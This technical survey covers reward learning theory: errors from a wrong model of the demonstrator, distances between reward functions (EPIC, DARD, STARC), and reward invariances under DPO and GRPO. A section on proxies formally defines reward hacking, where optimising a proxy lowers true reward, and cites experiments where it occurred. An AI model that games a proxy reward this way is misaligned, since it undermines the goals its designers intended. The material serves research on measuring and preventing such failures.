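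All of these results require the demonstrators to share one reward. If a person wants different things in different places, combining the data can rule out the correct explanation.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

The learner also has to assume a rule for how the person turns a reward into choices, and that rule is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the rule are harmless. They suppose the learner assumes one rule while the person follows another, then check whether the learned reward still has the same best policies as the person's true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order.

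A learner that only needs the best policy can wrongly assume that a person is Boltzmann-rational and still succeed, as long as the person takes every action some of the time and takes the optimal actions most often. Suppose that quitting, going direct and taking the detour are worth 2, 5 and 5.4, and a person chooses them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the learner infers that quitting is 0.5 worse than the detour and going direct is 0.9 worse. It wrongly ranks quitting above going direct, but it correctly identifies the detour as the best action.

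The learner can be wrong about $\beta$ and still get the whole ranking right, but it can't be wrong about anything else. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it doubles every gap, which only changes the scale. This works only if the true $\beta$ is the same in every state. If a person is careful in some situations and careless in others, the learner will exaggerate how much they care about the situations where they are careful.

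The same limit holds for a learner that assumes a maximum-entropy person. It ranks all policies correctly only if its one mistake is how much weight the person gives to acting randomly. Mistaking a maximum-entropy person for a Boltzmann-rational one can even change which action the learner considers best. Suppose one option ends the episode with a reward of 5, and another leads to a state with ten actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the second option is worth 4.5. But a maximum-entropy person with $\beta = 1$ also values choosing at random among the ten actions, which raises the option's value to about 6.6, so they usually take it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices would wrongly infer that the second option is better.

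A learner that assumes the person is perfectly optimal cannot treat any choice as an error. If the person takes the direct route even occasionally, the learner has to conclude that it is exactly as good as the detour.

Assuming the wrong discount is also harmful. Suppose someone with a discount of 0.8 takes the direct route more often than not. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 will infer that the direct route is better at 0.9, when the person's true reward favours the detour there. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate, so this kind of error is likely in practice.

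These standards are strict because a rule fails if even one possible reward would mislead the learner, however slightly. They don't measure how large a typical mistake would be. For that, Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

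## Measuring the distance between two rewards

A learned reward almost never matches the true one exactly, so it helps to know how far apart two rewards are, as well as whether they are equivalent. A useful distance should be small when an agent would lose little by using one reward in place of the other.

### Why subtraction misleads

The $L_2$ distance is an obvious way to compare two rewards, but it can be small when they favor different routes and large when they favor the same one. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of rewards. In the A–B example, the rewards for "direct", "detour" and the step from B to the end are 5, 0 and 6. The shaped version, with rewards of 5, 9 and −4, prefers the same route, but its distance from the original is $\sqrt{0 + 81 + 100} \approx 13.5$. Raising the original reward for "direct" to 6 gives a distance of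 only 1, yet it makes the direct route the best.

Scale causes a similar problem. If we divide every reward in the example by 1000, the result is only 0.016 away from its negative, even though the negative reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate object on these grounds to a 2023 analysis by Hong and colleagues, which used the $L_2$ distance to measure how much a wrong model of a person distorts the learned reward.

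Researchers have usually compared a learned reward with the true one indirectly, by training an agent on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can make a good reward look bad, if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad reward look good. Suppose a person ranks three destinations, and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The trained agent still goes to the first, so the error goes unnoticed until that destination becomes unreachable and the agent goes to the person's last choice.

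### Canonicalise, normalise, compare

We can compare rewards directly if we first remove the permissible differences. Canonicalisation replaces each reward with a standard member of its equivalence class, so rewards that differ only by shaping, for example, become identical. Normalisation then divides each result by its size to remove its scale. We then measure the distance between the two results.

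One way to canonicalise is to pick any policy $\pi$, use the same one for every reward, and calculate

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V_\pi(s) + \gamma V_\pi(S')\big].$$

The right-hand side equals $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, the amount an agent gains by taking action $a$ once instead of following $\pi$. Potential shaping shifts both terms by the same amount, and successor redistribution changes neither, so rewards that differ only in these ways give the same result.

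In the A–B example, let $\pi$ be the policy that takes "direct". Each cell lists the numbers for "direct", "detour" and the step from B to the end.

| Stage | Original | Shaped | "Direct" raised to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 5, 0, 6 | 5, 9, −4 | 6, 0, 6 |
| Canonicalised | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, −0.6, 0 |
| Normalised | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |

For the original reward, A has value 5 and B has value 6, so "detour" becomes $0 - 5 + 0.9 \times 6 = 0.4$. For the shaped reward, the values are 5 and −4, so "detour" becomes $9 - 5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.4$. The distance between these two rewards is now 0. Raising "direct" to 6 gives a reward that points in the opposite direction, at a distance of 2, the maximum for two lists of size 1.

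In the earlier count for 10 states and 4 actions, a reward could change in 369 of its 400 independent directions without affecting any expected return. Canonicalisation removes these directions and one more, which shifts the returns of all policies equally, leaving 30. Normalisation then moves every reward onto the surface of a sphere in this 30-dimensional space, except rewards that rank all policies equally, which stay at the centre.

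A distance that can be zero for two different rewards is called a pseudometric. It is still symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so going directly from $R_1$ to $R_3$ is never longer than going through $R_2$. Gleave and colleagues suggest a practical use for the triangle inequality. If consulting the true reward takes a lot of time or money, we can build a stand-in within a known distance $\epsilon$ of it and compare every learned reward with the stand-in. Each measured distance is then off by at most $\epsilon$.

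### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Gleave and colleagues designed the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), to work without any knowledge of the environment's dynamics. It canonicalises a reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. The term $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ is the average reward for leaving $s$. Shaping lowers this average by $\Phi(s)$, apart from a constant, so subtracting it cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ in the shaped reward. The average for leaving $s'$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term cancels the leftover constants.

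EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user also chooses, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalised rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the rewards don't need to be normalised separately.

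Because the states in the formula are independent, EPIC needs rewards for transitions that can't happen. The A–B example specifies only three rewards, but with three states and two actions, EPIC would need $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$, including one for going from the end back to A. This is a particular problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing like this appears in a reward model's training data, so the reward it assigns is close to arbitrary.

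Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The last term can still contain an impossible transition, because $S''$ is drawn to follow $s'$, not $S'$. But $S'$ and $S''$ are usually close together, so the robot no longer has to jump across the room. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

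*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. A STARC metric can use any linear canonicalisation that maps two rewards to the same reward exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. One example is the formula used in the A–B table, called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Another picks the smallest reward in each class. One can also choose how to measure size when normalising and how to measure the final distance.

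| | EPIC | DARD | STARC with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences it ignores | Scaling, shaping | Scaling, shaping | Scaling, shaping, successor redistribution |
| What it needs from the environment | Nothing, but it needs rewards for impossible transitions | A model of the transitions | Samples of next states, and the value of one fixed policy under each reward |
| What the user must cover | States, actions and transitions | Actions and transitions | Transitions, if there are too many to list |

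### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return that an agent loses, measured by the true reward, because it followed another reward. A regret bound limits this loss in terms of the distance between the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues prove such a bound for EPIC. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

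The number $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution fits the two optimal policies. At every time step, each transition may be at most $K$ times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution misses a transition that one of the policies makes, no such $K$ exists and there is no guarantee. Otherwise the bound holds for any dynamics, including unseen ones.

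The bound is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as 400. At that value and a discount of 0.9, the bound multiplies the distance by 64,000 times the size of the reward. If that size is 1 and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the regret can't exceed 20 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0003.

Skalse and colleagues raise a different objection, that the size of a reward is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a farmer gets 1 for planting and 0 for resting under one reward, and the reverse under another. Both rewards also add 100 whenever the next day is rainy. If we calculate EPIC with uniform distributions, the distance is only about 0.01, because the weather accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards. Yet the farmer can't affect the weather, and the best policy under one reward is the worst under the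 other. The STARC distance with VAL is 2, the maximum, because canonicalisation removes everything the farmer can't influence.

They therefore measure regret as a fraction of the range between the best and the worst policy. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

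This upper bound covers every pair of policies, so it applies even if training stops before reaching an optimal one. A distance is complete if it also gives a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a constant $L$ times the range times the distance. Soundness prevents the distance from being small when the possible loss is large, and completeness prevents it from being large when the possible loss is tiny. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that EPIC isn't sound in any environment.

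To illustrate the bounds, we put back the third action at A, "quit", which gives a reward of 2. The original returns are then 2, 5 and 5.4, with a range of 3.4. The table compares the original reward with three altered rewards, using VAL with the policy "direct" and the $L_2$ distance.

| Change to the original | STARC distance | Largest possible loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 to "direct" | 0.10 | 9% |
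| Raise "direct" to 6 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Reverse the sign of every reward | 2 | 100% |

Under the altered reward in the second row, always taking the detour has the same return as a mixed policy that goes direct 85% of the time and quits otherwise. Under the original reward, the mixed policy returns 4.55, 0.85 less than the detour. Without the option to quit, the same change put the two rewards at the maximum distance of 2, because the agent lost 0.4 by going direct and could not have lost more.

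EPIC isn't complete either. Skalse and colleagues prove that some rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically under any dynamics. One such pair is our earlier example, in which we swapped the rewards of 1 and 0.5 in a two-state environment. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is about 0.36. For comparison, Gleave and colleagues report a distance of 0.27 between two rewards on a small grid with a cliff, where the risk of slipping changes the best route under only one of the rewards.

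DARD has no proven upper bound. It isn't complete because, like EPIC, it treats a ticket that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability as different from one that always pays 5.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the distance is used. A positive distance between the two tickets is a false alarm if the odds are fixed, but EPIC should separate them if the odds might change. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would hold in unseen environments, and they note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in all of them. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward doesn't depend on the action, every policy has the same return and the regret is always zero. STARC metrics avoid this limit because they are defined for one environment at a time, but a STARC distance of zero in one environment guarantees nothing about the others. Skalse and colleagues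 reply that we can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act, which works if we know those dynamics or can sample from them.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Skalse (2025), in a summary also titled *STARC*, concludes that nobody can improve on STARC metrics without losing some of their desirable properties. But constant factors can matter a great deal to someone choosing between two learned rewards, since two STARC metrics can rank them differently by distance from the true reward.

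### Proxies that can never be hacked

We might hope for a reward that differs from the true one but never leads an agent astray. Designers often use a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for what they really want, and reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy makes things worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

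$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are an unhackable pair if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The proxy may still rank two policies equally when the true reward ranks one higher, or rank one higher when the true reward ranks them equally. A reward that ranks all policies equally is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward. Such a reward is called trivial because nobody can use it to choose a policy.

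Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions based only on the current state) only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all these policies in the same order. So a useful proxy that can never be hacked must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The A–B example shows that a proxy can mislead even if its only error is to treat two unequal policies as equal. Suppose the agent can again quit, go direct or take the detour, and the proxy raises the return for going direct from 5 to 5.4, so that it ties with the detour. The proxy doesn't reverse any preference among these three policies. But the earlier policy that mixes the detour with occasional quitting returns 5.23 under both rewards, so switching from it to going direct raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

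A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has a single direction in which the return rises fastest. If two non-trivial rewards have different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action some of the time can change slightly in any direction, including this one. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out such a step, because these sets also contain policies that can change slightly in any direction.

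Unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any of three rooms, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

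They admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find that pair. The definition is also symmetric, although a complicated policy with a high true return and a low proxy return does little harm if training never reaches it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. It argues that a good definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

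Hackable proxies often fail in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before deployment.

The theorem also shows why a graded distance is useful. Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable exactly when their STARC distance is zero, which a learned reward will almost never achieve. The regret bounds are therefore useful in practice, because they limit how much an agent could lose when the distance is not zero.

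### Tests in simulated environments

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which is correct everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table lists each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of policies trained on it.

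| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

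Among the four learned rewards, those with smaller distances have better returns, and their order is the same in every column. The pattern also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Mirage shows how much the distance depends on coverage. It is the most misleading reward in the table, but it looks perfect under the expert's moves because an expert never goes near the false goal. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reveals the problem.

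Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC ranks learned rewards wrongly. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, with coverage from random moves, a reward learned from comparisons had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from reward labels (0.182), even though policies trained on them had true returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, gave the correct order. In a second environment, they built a reward that was correct on every possible transition and random on impossible ones. Its distance to the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

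DARD also has a weakness when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. All the transitions it compares then have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the reward model outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues observed this in the kind of maze that Gleave and colleagues had used.

In the largest comparison, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and calculated how well each of 223 ways of comparing rewards correlated with the regret between optimal policies. With the $L_2$ norm throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. The correlations also depended on the norm. Switching VAL to the $L_1$ norm, which adds up absolute differences, raised its correlation to 0.873, while one combination of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation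 to 0.052. A version of VAL that doesn't remove successor redistribution could do as well as the full version when the norm gave little weight to unlikely transitions.

These figures are for random rewards in small environments, where the distance can be calculated exactly. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in the continuous robot-arm task, the order came out as expected but the sizes didn't:

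| Compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, smaller target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

They suggest the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. A user who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

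### Larger reward models

Coverage gets harder as environments grow. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both average over transitions that may be missing from the data, and the missing values distort the canonicalised reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonicalisation to make it less sensitive to the gaps. They report that their distance is better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent, in settings including the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records.

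They also object that STARC metrics take too much computation. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training a policy, but VAL needs a value function for each reward, and calculating one can take about as much work as finding a good policy. Skalse and colleagues consider the computation acceptable because the policy stays fixed and a neural network can learn its values.

Researchers have started to use these distances on learned rewards in robotics. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC distance as a training objective instead of a test, training a reward model on images to minimize its distance from a target reward.

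*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that revise a reward function over several rounds. Revision didn't bring the rewards any closer to the benchmark's own reward by EPIC distance, and the distance hardly predicted how well the trained policies scored. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated movement tasks, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks.

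This is consistent with the theory, because EPIC gives only an upper bound on regret. A reward that gives 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others, for example, can be far from the original and still have the same best policy. The set-up may also have hidden a relationship. The study kept only the best reward from each round, which left out the poor ones that a distance should detect most easily. It also drew its transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looked perfect. Even so, EPIC isn't a reliable way to tell which of several decent rewards will train the best policy.

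All of these tests also had a reference reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for offline evaluation when true rewards are available, but they usually aren't available for a reward model that scores a language model's answers. When there is no reference reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with each other and looking for clusters. They assume that several methods are more likely to agree on a correct reward than on the same wrong one. That assumption fails if the methods share a source of error, such as the same misled evaluators.

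Text also makes the calculations difficult. If a state is the text so far and an action adds a word, almost every pair of states that EPIC draws is an impossible transition, such as a jump from a half-finished recipe to the middle of a legal contract. VAL avoids these jumps, but it requires the expected score of every partial answer under a fixed policy, which means sampling many completions and rescoring them all for each reward model. A sample of ordinary answers is also unlikely to include the rare ones that a model might learn to exploit.

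## Shifts and rescalings of language-model rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. If we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action that ends the episode, we avoid the difficulties with word-by-word transitions. A reward model gives a single score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ to prompt $x$. With only one step and a potential of zero at the end, potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, from this score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that shaping and prompt-only shifts are the same in this setting.

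### Comparing two responses

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry model as the link between scores and choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the earlier rule for noisy comparisons of trajectories, with $\beta = 1$ and one step. Scores of 2 and 1 mean that people prefer the first response with probability 0.731. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. Doubling the original scores to 4 and 2 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.881.

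The rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ predict the same comparisons for any function $f$ of the prompt $x$. As with trajectories, the comparison probabilities determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so two rewards that predict the same comparisons can differ only by a constant for each prompt. A learned reward can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly without being the true reward, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) observes.

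*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) writes the model in terms of strengths, $e^r$. Scores of 2 and 1 become strengths of 7.39 and 2.72, and adding a constant to the scores multiplies both strengths by the same factor. In Stevens's terms, the strengths form a ratio scale for each prompt. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but the assumed amount of noise sets their unit, so a gap of 1 means by definition that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time.

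### The best policy under a penalty

Developers next train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. A model that maximised the score alone could drift towards strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

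The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\lambda > 0$ is the penalty weight. To find the best policy, we define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x).$$

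If we substitute this into the objective, the reference model cancels and we get $\lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy.

Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi_r$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\lambda}$, so the factor cancels. The shifts that don't change the best policy are therefore exactly those that don't change the comparisons. The table shows the probability of the better of two responses when both are equally likely under the reference model.

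| Scores | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Preferred in comparisons | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 102 and 101 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

In the last row, doubling the penalty weight cancels the doubling of the scores, because the best policy depends on the scores and the penalty weight only through their ratio $r/\lambda$. The two probabilities agree in the first three rows because the reference model is uniform and $\lambda$ is 1. If the reference model gave the better response a probability of 0.1, the best policy for scores of 2 and 1 would raise it to 0.232.

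### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this shared invariance to remove a stage of training. The rearranged formula above writes any reward as a comparison between two policies plus $\lambda\log Z(x)$. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

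$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces $\pi_r$ with the language model and adjusts the model's weights until this formula fits the recorded comparisons. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

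Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that DPO loses no generality by using one reward from each equivalence class. That reward is $r(x,y) - \lambda\log Z(x)$, a canonicalisation in the earlier sense. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\lambda = 1$, scores of 2 and 1 give $\log Z = 1.62$, so the canonicalised scores are 0.38 and −0.62. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same canonicalised scores.

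These standard scores are 0 for a response when the best policy gives it the same probability as the reference model does, so the zero point depends on the reference. If the reference gives the better response a probability of 0.1, the standard scores become 0.84 and −0.16, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

### What each use tolerates

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which response is kept, even if the function differs between prompts. For example, cubing scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, so the first response still has the highest score.

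Policy-gradient methods are more sensitive to shifts. They generate responses and then change the probability of each one in proportion to its score. If two responses score 102 and 101, each update strongly raises the probability of whichever one was sampled, and the small difference between them becomes clear only after averaging over many samples. So a shift that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make training unstable, as Rafailov and colleagues note. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt.

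Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, goes further. It generates a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and replaces each score by an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If every score in the group changes to $a\,r_i + b$ with $a > 0$, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a s$, so the advantages stay the same. The constants $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

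| Scores of three responses | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10, 0, −10 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 5, −2, −3 | 1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |

In the last row, cubing the scores turns a neutral middle response into one that training discourages, so GRPO isn't invariant to every increasing transformation. Groups of two are an exception because their advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference between the two scores remains.

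GRPO therefore doesn't optimise towards the best policy derived above. Doubling every score would make that policy favour high scores more strongly, but it has no effect on GRPO's advantages or on its KL penalty. Many implementations of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), have a milder version of this effect because they divide the rewards by their standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this multiplies the effective penalty weight by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 4, a penalty weight of 1 acts like a weight of 4 on the original scores.

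The next table collects the changes that each use tolerates.

| Use | Changes that leave the result alone |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons | A shift for each prompt |
| Best policy with a KL penalty | A shift for each prompt; a common rescaling if $\lambda$ changes with it |
| Best-of-n selection | Any increasing function for each prompt |
| GRPO | A shift and a positive rescaling for each prompt |
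| GRPO without division by $s$ | A shift for each prompt |
| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | One increasing function for all prompts, if the threshold moves with it |
| Deciding which of two models has the higher average score on the same prompts | A shift for each prompt, and one positive rescaling for all |

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Dividing by $s$ changes how much each prompt counts, so it is more than a change of units. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect for tasks where an automatic checker gives each response 1 or 0. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, then $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The update moves the model from the wrong responses towards the right ones with a strength of $s$ if GRPO divides by $s$, and $s^2$ otherwise.

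With eight responses, an evenly split group gives a strength of 0.5 with division by the standard deviation and 0.25 without it. A group with one correct response gives 0.33 and 0.11, respectively. The harder prompt therefore gets 66% of the evenly split prompt's weight with division, but only 44% without it. For large groups, the version without division maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The rewards themselves don't determine either weighting, so choosing a method also means choosing how to weigh progress on one prompt against progress on another.

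The division can also magnify meaningless differences. Suppose three attempts at a task all fail, and the designer has added tiny shaping rewards of 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The advantages are again 1.22, 0 and −1.22, as large as for real differences in success. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the coefficient on such a shaping term cancels in groups where every attempt fails, so a small coefficient doesn't keep the term's influence small there. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores are noisy and often close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses.

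Still, removing the division isn't always an improvement. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. GRPO got the format right 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Normalising the two rewards separately before combining them raised the format figure to 81%. When a designer adds rewards together, their relative units determine which one dominates, even if the training method is invariant to the units of the total.

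### Invariance as a defence against reward hacking

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses GRPO's invariance for protection. It trains a model on mathematics problems with a checker that sees only the final answer. If every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. For those groups, VeriGate switches to a second reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the response, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.

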